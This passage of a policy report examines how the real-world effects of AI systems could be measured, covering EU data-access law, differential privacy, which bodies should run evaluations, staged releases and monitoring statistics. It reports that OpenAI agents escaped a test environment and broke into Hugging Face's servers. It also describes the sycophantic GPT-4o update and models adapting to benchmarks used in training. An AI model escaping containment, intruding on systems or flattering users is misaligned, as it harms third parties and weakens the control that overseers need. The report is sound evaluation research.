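The drawback in the last row would make the figures hard to interpret, because a fall in closed accounts could mean either that fewer people were misusing the system or that the company had stopped catching them. Downtime data deserves a higher priority than its drawback suggests. An outage is a small natural experiment, but researchers can use it only if they know exactly when and where it happened.

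The list is a starting point, and its authors expect governments to learn which figures are useful by requesting some and analysing them.

### Asking, requiring and collecting

Voluntary sharing is the quickest way to get data. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. But the companies that volunteer may be those with the most flattering figures, and any of them can stop sharing. Twitter, now X, withdrew academics' free access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Losing such a source can end a longitudinal study halfway through.

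The law can also require data from companies that would not share it voluntarily. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the statistics office to compel businesses to answer surveys, and the EU's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents. But officials need to know enough about the industry to ask for the right data.

Researchers can bypass companies by asking users to donate their conversations. WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, came from people who had agreed to share them. Donors can also answer questionnaires or share their exam results, so researchers can connect how someone used AI to what happened next. Researchers can rarely do this with company logs.

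Donated conversations can misrepresent chatbot use because some users are less likely than others to donate. If 4% of users discuss their debts with a chatbot, and they are half as likely as other users to donate, they would make up only about 2% of donors (0.02 ÷ 0.98). Collecting ten times as many conversations would not correct this error. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives they write about.

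Secure research rooms allow closer study of sensitive records. Approved researchers analyse the data on a controlled computer system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Governments have long used such rooms for tax and health records. NCSES, a US statistics agency, describes a single process for requesting confidential federal data; the process was in its third year in 2025. According to the scheme's newsletter, a new portal will let researchers find and request restricted data from different agencies in one place. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups has some of the same advantages, but Anthropic ran the analyses, so the groups could not explore the data themselves.

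### What happened when researchers had a legal right

The law can also give researchers a right to request data for questions they choose. The main precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers internal data, which only researchers vetted by a regulator can use.

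A national regulator decides on each Article 40(4) application, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions. Among other things, the data must be necessary and proportionate to the research, the research must help explain a "systemic risk" in the EU, and the results must be free to read. If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the company a formal request. The law firm Matheson notes that the regulator also has to weigh the company's confidentiality concerns, and can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

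This route opened in late October 2025. According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) summarizes a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had not yet approved any applications.

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, submitted one of the first applications for vetted access. It wants to find out how many people still visit websites after a Google search instead of just reading the AI-written summary. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) implies that the group already has this access, but AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, which fits Weller's account.

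The application process is demanding. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data by researchers who study how paying people for content affects commercial and political posts. They applied on 28 October 2025 and learned on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven criteria. The decision took about 16 weeks, longer than the gap between the releases of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

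The public-data route has been open for longer, but it also has problems. In 2024 interface, a think tank, reported that researchers faced significant hurdles and that the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying. Weller says platforms still disagree about what counts as public. The law doesn't define "data" either. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean ready-made, anonymized statistics, which are of little use to researchers who study what people write.

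The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply by January 2027, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. It is unsettled whether the law also covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, but they suggest that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

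Even on a generous reading, Article 40 would support only some of the studies researchers want to do. The risks it covers include harm to users' mental wellbeing, so a study of emotional dependence could qualify, but a study of whether ChatGPT makes accountants faster probably could not. The public-data route would be of little help, because most chatbot conversations are private.

The most valuable internal data may come from the companies' own experiments. Weller said researchers had asked platforms for the results of their A/B tests. If a company has randomly assigned millions of users to a warmer or cooler version of a chatbot, its records contain the comparison group that outside researchers struggle to create.

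### Adding noise to protect privacy

Removing names from data doesn't make people anonymous. Rao and colleagues give the example of incident reports about AI agents, in which times and other details could help an outsider identify the user. Published totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a company reports that five people in a village asked its chatbot about bankruptcy, and the figure drops to four in the week that one resident closes an account, the neighbours can guess that this resident was one of the five.

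Differential privacy, which OpenAI uses for its published statistics, prevents this by adding a random number to each count. In a common version, where each person adds at most one to a count,

typical size of the noise = 1 ÷ ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets how much one person's data can affect what the company publishes. With ε = 0.1, including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any given result by at most about 10%. The typical size of the noise is then 10, and the published figure is within 30 of the truth 95% of the time.

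| True number of users | Range of published figures (95%) | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,970 to 5,030 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 470 to 530 | 6% |
| 50 | 20 to 80 | 60% |
| 5 | −25 to 35 | 600% |

Noise that barely changes a count of 5,000 makes a count of 5 useless. The published figure for five users would be below zero about 30% of the time.

The loss of accuracy therefore mainly affects studies of small groups, such as speakers of a minority language or people with a rare illness. A system may serve these people worst, since developers also have less data about them. Choosing ε = 1 would narrow the range for five users to between 2 and 8, but it would protect privacy much less, because one person's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7.

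Combining groups helps if the company does it before adding the noise. Suppose 40 regions each have five users with a rare illness. The true total is 200, but a researcher who adds up the 40 published figures could easily be off by 175. If the company counts all 200 users first and adds noise once, the error is usually below 30, though the researcher still learns nothing about any single region.

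A company that adds noise to its figures has to limit how much it reveals overall, because someone who asked the same question a hundred times could average most of the noise away. Under the simplest method, publishing ten different tables about the same people within that limit requires ten times as much noise in each table as publishing only one. Noise therefore suits figures for the general public, while a secure research room is better for studying small groups, because approved researchers can work with exact records and only the results need protection.

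### Trade secrets and the risk of being sued

Companies also have business reasons to withhold data. A breakdown of AI use by industry could show competitors where to look for customers, and a host's promises to its business customers may prevent it from sharing those customers' logs. These concerns are real, but Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety when governments have kept post-market monitoring fully confidential. Companies could reduce the commercial harm by publishing figures a few months late or in broad bands, and giving a regulator the exact figures.

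Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that outside evaluators also need secrecy, because a developer that sees their test questions could train its model on them. They argue that access arrangements should protect both parties.

Some researchers collect data without permission, for example by scraping, which means using a program to copy a service's output. Weller considers scraping a necessary addition to Article 40, but it can put researchers at legal risk. In a 2024 report, NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, listed possible claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and breaking a site's terms of service. Some of the people it consulted proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would shield research into AI risks from such claims. A safe harbour would help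 outsiders who test what a chatbot writes but would not give them internal records.

### Models that leave no central log

Methods that rely on a company's records don't work if the company has none. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many users still rent servers from a cloud company, which keeps some record of how much they use. But when people run a model on their own machines, its use is spread across many small operators, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data on this use at scale would be difficult.

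Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, since one download could serve a hospital with thousands of staff or sit unused on a student's laptop. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in a model's output, could help trace text found online, but people who want to hide their use of AI can often remove them.

Missing logs from models run on private machines can also distort figures for other models. Suppose logs show 90 million conversations with commercial chatbots in a year, and an agency receives 120 reports of harm, few of which name the model. Dividing the reports by the conversations gives 1.3 reports per million. If another 10 million conversations took place on private machines and led to 40 of the reports, the true rates are 0.9 per million for the commercial chatbots and 4 per million for the private ones. The estimate of 1.3 would overstate the rate for commercial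 chatbots and hide the higher rate for private ones.

Surveys and donated conversations are the best available ways to fill this gap because the data comes from people rather than companies. Incident forms should also have fields for which model was involved and where it was running. Open-weight models have an advantage in trials, though, because researchers can run a fixed version, as Kirk and colleagues did, and keep complete logs with participants' consent.

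### From access to evidence

Major AI companies have now committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. Access to data is also not enough to measure impact. A researcher with every ChatGPT conversation from the past year would still have no record of what users did next and no comparison showing what would have happened without ChatGPT.

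Researchers who receive raw records also need to know how the company made them, including which products and accounts are missing and when definitions changed. OpenAI's Signals data, for example, leave out Codex. Researchers need permission to publish results that the company dislikes.

Investigators may need less data than they think if they start from the comparison they want to make. To study the hiring software, an investigator could ask each employer when it began using the product and what share of applicants over 50 got an interview in each month from two years before that date to two years after. This would take about 50 numbers per employer and no applicants' names. Because employers will have started at different times, those not yet using the software can serve as a comparison group for those already using it.

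## Choosing who should run the measurement

An employer could ignore a university researcher who asked when it started using AI hiring software and whom it had interviewed since. It would probably answer a regulator that could fine it. But the regulator might not have the staff to analyse the answers, and the maker of the software, which does, has an obvious interest in the result. Seven criteria help in comparing the candidates:

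- Access: can the body get the logs, records and people it needs?
- Independence: can anyone with a stake in the result choose the questions, block publication or cut off the money?
- Skill: does it understand both AI and study design?
- Speed: can it finish before the system is out of date?
- Lasting funds: will it still exist when a five-year study ends?
- Power to act: can it make anyone fix what it finds?
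- Public trust: would people who dislike a result still believe it?

Access to data and independence often conflict. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outside reviewers may not get critical data, while internal reviewers may have a conflict of interest.

### Developers

Developers have usage logs, can randomly assign features to millions of users, and can change a product the day a problem appears. They also decide what to publish. In the job advertisement *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, OpenAI seeks someone to study AI's effects on wellbeing, learning and trust using the company's data. It offers external publication "where appropriate", which leaves that decision to the company.

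In late 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but, because it releases AI into the world, also had to take responsibility for the outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

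The eWeek report, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* and Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* all repeat WIRED's account, so they count as one source. WIRED saw Kwon's message but relied on unnamed people for the farewell message and the claim of growing caution. None of the three reports names a study that OpenAI held back.

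OpenAI has since published work on job losses. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, by whether AI is likely to automate, reorganize or expand them, or leave them mostly alone. But Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answered to the company's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI lists both this study and *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) under "Global Affairs" on its website. So the people who manage OpenAI's public image have had authority over its economists, though the dispute doesn't prove censorship.

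Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is honest. Suppose a company runs 20 studies, and half of them reflect well on its product. If it publishes nine of the good results and three of the bad ones, readers see 12 studies, 75% of them favourable. A public list of every study the company starts, with its main outcome, would at least reveal that eight were missing.

### Government AI institutes

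A government institute can hire specialists, handle confidential information and work without a product to sell, but its priorities can change with the government. In June 2025, the US commerce secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and redirected it towards competitiveness and national security. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) write in *The Law of Evaluation* that CAISI's focus has shifted away from how AI affects people in the United States and narrowed to measuring what rival countries' AI can do.

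CAISI still works on the subject. Its March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems in use, by Rao and colleagues, left out society-wide indicators and listed "Who Monitors?" among its open questions. Four of the report's eight authors had left NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by the time it came out. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that NIST was continuing its ARIA programme, but they wrote before NIST published its planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September. The bigger concern is that an institute losing staff this quickly may be unable to run a study lasting several years.

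Britain's AI Security Institute has stronger political support and a record of relevant research, including trials of dangerous skills and of companion chatbots. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share. The government is offering the institute's help with independent evaluation and asking companies to be transparent, so the institute still depends on their cooperation.

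The institute has also been willing to deliver bad news. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's directors told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The letter is only weak evidence of independence, because the prime minister asked for it to be published and it supported his argument. Reporting that an AI system the government had bought was failing would be stronger evidence.

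### Statistical agencies and sector regulators

Statistical agencies are better placed to measure change across a whole society because they survey people and firms that don't use AI, repeat their surveys for decades, and often have the legal power to require answers. But their data can be slow to arrive. The Danish study of chatbots at work appeared in 2026 with official records that ended in 2024. Statistical agencies also can't order a company to change its product.

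Sector regulators can often run the measurement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has given the nonprofit ECRI a contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the method and wants to measure how devices perform over time. ECRI has also expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

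The only source for details of the contract is ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. In his talk on 18 November, he did not give a timetable, say what the contract is worth or name any hospitals. It is too early to judge whether the arrangement works.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a hospital gets from having a clinician check an AI system's reading of an X-ray. Suppose the system makes a serious error on 2% of X-rays. If clinicians catch 90% of the errors, 2 patients in 1,000 are affected, but if they only glance at the image and catch 30%, 14 are. The hospital could find out which catch rate is closer to its own by having a second specialist re-read a random sample. Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who can take it out of use. Someone also has to decide when the device is safe to bring back.

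A regulator's expertise is usually limited to its sector. The FDA can study an AI device in an operating theatre, but its rules may not cover a general chatbot that a patient asks about chest pain at home, even though the consequences could be just as serious.

### Independent bodies that need an invitation

METR has the skill to study AI companies and sells no AI products, but it usually needs a company's permission to see internal evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, which is fast for an accident investigation.

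In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although he said talking to METR was his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now tell outside investigators less.

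It matters who chooses and pays the outside evaluator. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in India by Esther Duflo and others on auditors who measured factories' pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid these auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully. An AI company that hires its own evaluator, even an honest one, is closer to the arrangement in which factories chose and paid their auditors.

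Kim and colleagues offer outside reviewers a fuller procedure, with a rubric, a report template, and interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing help at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They found problems specific to each system. But they were testing their own method, and they did not try to show that organizations that score well on it get better results.

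### FRAME's shared test site

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is a proposed way to avoid asking companies for their data at all. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that few organizations can afford their own panel of testers, and that small local studies rarely use methods similar enough to compare. FRAME would give them a shared test environment and common methods:

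1. A sponsor, such as a transport company, works with FRAME's members on realistic tasks, for example rerouting deliveries after a road closes.
2. A large remote panel does the tasks with a commercial AI system. Panel members describe where they got confused, worked around the AI or gave up, and software records whether they used it or overrode its advice.
3. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same tasks without people.
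4. People and a language model sort both sets of records using the same written rubric.
5. A "metrics hub" turns the results into indicators of use, working patterns, access for different groups, risk, value to organizations and long-term cultural effects.

The difference between the panel and the scripted sessions would show how much a system's results depend on the people using it. FRAME would recreate a workplace's tasks and could recruit people such as qualified nurses, so a hospital would not have to hand over records. But a nurse doing an assigned task for researchers isn't caring for her own patients, which makes the design more like ARIA's field testing than a field trial. Comparing the panel with the scripted sessions also wouldn't show what the people could have done without AI.

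Virginia State University hosts FRAME, and both authors work at Civitaas Insights, which manages it. Sponsors would pay for trials, special panels and detailed results, while the public would see some headline figures. Sponsors may suggest questions, but the university's policies govern methods, analysis and publication. This arrangement protects the answers from sponsors' influence better than it protects the choice of questions, because a company that suspects its chatbot wastes people's time can decline to sponsor a study of that. The paper describes a plan and reports no results, so FRAME's independence and the usefulness of its indicators are untested.

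### What accident boards and drug regulators can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board can open an investigation without a company's invitation, demand records and testimony, and examine wreckage. Airliners have to carry recorders, so evidence usually survives a crash. US law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight them. The board can't write safety rules, but it publishes recommendations, and the transportation department has to respond.

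Drug regulators have more direct power. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The agency can also require safety studies after approval, order changes to the label and withdraw a drug from the market. The company therefore has a strong reason to produce the evidence.

AI has no general equivalent of an accident board or drug approval. OpenAI chose who would investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and developers of general chatbots don't need comparable approval from a US regulator. An accident board for AI would be most useful for serious, identifiable events, with companies legally required to preserve logs. It would do little for harms such as a gradual loss of skill, where there is no single event to investigate. Drug-style approval is harder to copy because developers can release several new versions in a year, but a regulator could still require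 a study of a product's effects that starts after release and continues across versions.

### A legal basis for continuing evaluation

Ho, Martin and Tagal argue that US law already gives federal agencies much of the authority they need to evaluate the AI they use. They begin with a law school that nearly signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, but got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency would have had firmer grounds to refuse, because current White House guidance requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI and to keep the right to test it.

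That guidance can change with each administration, so Ho and colleagues also look for support in older laws. The table lists their main proposals, along with evidence that agencies can comply with those laws without learning much.

| Law | Proposed use for AI | Weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Government Performance and Results Act (1993) | Yearly performance figures for every AI project | Agencies have set goals they could reliably meet |
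| Evidence Act (2018) | Pilots and randomized trials of high-stakes systems | Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan covers none |
| Purchasing and technology investment rules | Suppliers provide continuing evidence of quality | A border-screening system beat every target, but none covered its accuracy |

A trial in Colorado shows why agencies should sometimes look beyond performance figures. Researchers, including Ho and Martin, tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefits claims. Staff liked the tool, and results were better than in the past, but staff who used it were no faster than a control group. It may have had another benefit, making different reviewers' work more consistent.

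Money is a bigger obstacle than legal authority. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a small federal unit, had completed more than 120 evaluations across agencies since 2015, but it no longer exists. Some advocates want to reserve 1% of programme budgets for evaluation. A $200 million programme would then have $2 million for evaluation, roughly what the eight-week laboratory trial of AI and novices cost.

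Ho and colleagues also suggest an "MDRC for AI", named after a nonprofit founded in the 1970s with money from the Ford Foundation and federal agencies to run randomized trials of social programmes. A philanthropic fund could pay for the first studies, but the fund they propose would spend all its money and close, so it could start long-term studies that it couldn't finish.

Ho and colleagues' legal argument is strongest for AI that the government buys. It doesn't show that anyone has the authority to study how a private chatbot affects its users. Within government, banning contract clauses that forbid testing would be an easy first step. To the objection that evaluation slows innovation, they reply that it makes suppliers compete on results instead of marketing. That is plausible, but requiring a trial for every small purchase would slow innovation, so they reserve trials for the highest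 stakes.

### The measurement trap

More evaluation won't help if everyone learns to satisfy the evaluator. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI oversight relies too heavily on metrics. Once a measure becomes a target, people optimize the measure, as when schools teach to the test. They argue that the problem is worse with AI because benchmarks can feed directly into training, so a model can adapt without anyone having to work out how to beat the test. They favour oversight through learning and inquiry.

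This criticism applies most strongly to benchmarks that developers can train on. Memorizing answers won't improve a model's effect on next year's hospital admissions. Gasser and colleagues also understate the role of people, since developers choose what to reward in training and can keep some tests out of it. But measures of real-world results can fail in the same way, as they did when federal agencies set themselves easy goals. A body that can only update a fixed dashboard is much easier to satisfy, so a measuring body should be free to change its questions, keep some of them private and interview people about problems that no indicator covers.

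### The proposed Manchester Compact

The British government wants countries to agree on some of these powers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. It has four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
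- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles address two of the main weaknesses of current arrangements: companies control publication, and outsiders need an invitation. But the announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen to a company that refused. And because the checks concern how developers manage risks, a study of whether AI tutors help pupils would probably have to be arranged another way.

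Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Common rules would make it harder for companies to avoid checks by moving to another country. But the rules could take years to negotiate, and in the meantime Britain's own institute would still be asking companies for access.

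### Dividing the work

The table rates each kind of body on the seven criteria. The ratings are rough judgements, and those for public trust are the least certain.

| | Access | Independence | Skill | Speed | Lasting funds | Power to act | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High | Low | High | High | High while profitable | High, over their own products | Low |
| Government AI institutes | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Depends on the government | Low | Medium |
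| Statistical agencies | High for surveys, low for logs | High | High in statistics, lower in AI | Low | High | Low | High |
| Sector regulators | High in their sector | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Independent bodies | Low without permission | High if developers don't pay | High | High | Low | Low | Medium |

No type of organisation in the table does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to split the work. Developers would keep the logs, run experiments and list every study they start. Statistical agencies would survey the public and employers, and run the long-term panels. Sector regulators would collect incident reports and decide when a product has to change. AI institutes would test for dangerous skills, where secrecy is necessary. A public fund would choose and pay independent researchers to design and analyse the most contested studies.

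Suppose parents complain that a chatbot keeps teenagers awake. The developer may already have randomly assigned some users to a version that sends fewer late-night messages. Independent researchers could analyse that experiment, and a statistical agency could ask its survey panel about sleep. If both sets of results suggested harm, a regulator could require the version that sends fewer messages.

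One objection to this arrangement is that every handover takes time. Researchers who applied for TikTok's data under EU law were refused after about 16 weeks. Three such delays in a row would take about 48 weeks, during which the chatbot might change several times. Another objection is that sharing responsibility can leave nobody responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, says that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates their work, which leaves gaps where people can't get redress.

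A single agency with its own researchers, legal access to data and the power to act would be faster than several separate bodies, and would probably be better for an urgent danger. It would also be easier to capture or close. The United States lost its Office of Evaluation Sciences, but its statistical agencies could keep publishing because they were separate. Keeping the bodies separate but naming one to lead each study and set deadlines for the others would remove some of the delay without letting one budget decision end all the measurement.

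## Deciding what to do with the results

Suppose the studies show that a chatbot's late-night messages make teenagers sleep less. The developer could warn parents, stop the messages, go back to an earlier version, or add a test that the next version has to pass before release. Some teenagers will already have lost sleep by then, but releasing new versions in stages keeps the number small.

### Releasing a model in stages

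*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes the usual stages. In a shadow deployment, the new model responds to real requests but users don't see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new model, and the developer compares its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. A/B tests then measure wider effects. The clinic with the blood-pressure assistant could plan its release like this, with invented limits:

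| Stage | Who gets the answers | What the clinic measures | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody | Nurses' ratings of 500 answers | More than two dangerous answers |
| Canary | 5% of patients | Patients who mention a warning sign but don't phone | More than one in ten of them |
| Trial | A random half of patients | Blood pressure and emergency visits | A clear rise in emergency visits |
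| Full release | Everyone | A monthly sample of answers, plus incident reports | Accuracy more than 4 points below its starting level |

The clinic should write down the limits before the first stage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic triggers for going back to the old version. Choosing the limits is harder than enforcing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how much risk to accept among the field's unsolved problems.

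The old and new versions also need to run at the same time, or a flu outbreak could look like an effect of the upgrade. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a developer retrains a model because conditions have changed, the same change may have corrupted the new version. Going back to the old version may not help either. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces different images, every earlier version of its software may misread them.

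### How OpenAI missed a flattering model

OpenAI already had several of these checks when it released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's automated tests generally looked good and that users in a small A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and relied on the positive response from users. It released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

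About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many were exposed to the update despite the quick rollback. A slower release would have helped only if someone had been measuring sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a larger A/B test with the same ratings would have produced even stronger support for the update.

OpenAI responded by allowing concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when its metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for new models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports an emotional reliance score of 0.507 for the August 2025 model and 0.976 for the October one. But the company warns that error rates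 on these tests don't represent average use, so the rise doesn't show how many fewer users became dependent.

### Turning failures into better tests

Evidence from use can also change who takes part in later tests, as it did when failure reports in the FDA's MAUDE database led to the guidance on device trials that Weidinger and colleagues describe. Suppose, for example, that a device fails for 10% of people with dark skin and 1% of everyone else. In a trial of 200 people that includes 10 with dark skin, you would expect one failure among those 10 and about two among the rest, which reveals no pattern. With 100 people in each group, you would expect ten failures among people with dark skin and one among the others.

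AI developers can reuse real conversations in a similar way, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the company fixed its forecasts before looking at any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, among types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The method works least well for agents, because their behaviour depends on files and online services that the simulation has to imitate.

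### Checking every month without false alarms

An AI health tool that was safe at release can get worse as patients, equipment or medical practice change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for monitoring after release. The review looked at gaps in reporting, so some makers may monitor their tools without publishing a plan.

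Dolin and colleagues want makers to set two limits in advance, the largest acceptable fall in performance and a minimum standard. The first test raises an alarm if the data clearly show that

performance before release − performance now > largest acceptable fall

Repeating an ordinary test increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a tool for reading X-rays performs exactly at the acceptable limit, and a hospital tests it every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Testing ten groups of patients separately raises that chance to 99.8%. Staff who keep getting false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms.

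Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms however often someone checks the results, but they don't work through an example. We can build one with the imaginary gambler from the section on incident reports. Suppose the tool misread 8% of X-rays before release and the hospital will accept up to 12%. A specialist checks a random sample. The gambler starts with 1 dollar, which is multiplied by 1.5 for each misreading and by 0.82 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.93, for each correct reading. At an error rate of 12% the bet is fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. If the error rate jumps to 18% at the start, the gambler typically reaches 20 dollars after about 200 checked X-rays.

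If the tool works well for months before it fails, the gambler will have lost nearly everything by then. The hospital can avoid this by splitting the dollar into 12 equal stakes and starting a new bet each month. The yearly risk of a false alarm stays at 5%, but each stake now has to grow 240-fold, which takes about 360 checked X-rays, or about seven months at 50 checks a month. If the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month, the tool would make about 700 more errors in that time than at its original error rate.

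More checking would find the problem sooner, but specialists' time is expensive, and the correct diagnosis may emerge only months later or never. Dolin and colleagues consider this shortage of correct answers a central obstacle to monitoring, and it probably helps explain why so few makers plan to monitor their tools. The researchers' framework covers tools that make predictions, not chatbots, whose answers are often harder to mark as right or wrong.

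### When measuring comes too late

Some harms can't be undone even if they are noticed in the first stage of a release. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, withdrawing the model won't stop the disease. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore suggested releasing research papers first, then online access, and the weights last. Other harms develop so slowly that they appear only after the last stage.

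Rare harms can also go unnoticed in a large early stage. If each user has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of no incidents among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. Any rate below 3 ÷ n therefore remains plausible even if no incidents occur.

| Users with no incidents | Highest plausible rate | People harmed among a billion users, at that rate |
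|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

The rule assumes that early users resemble later ones and that every incident is discovered. If only a tenth of incidents are discovered, the 300,000 in the first row becomes 3 million.

A clean record can be dangerously reassuring. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Nine successes are compatible with a 28% risk of disaster on each launch, according to the exact formula, which is more accurate than the rule of three for so few launches.

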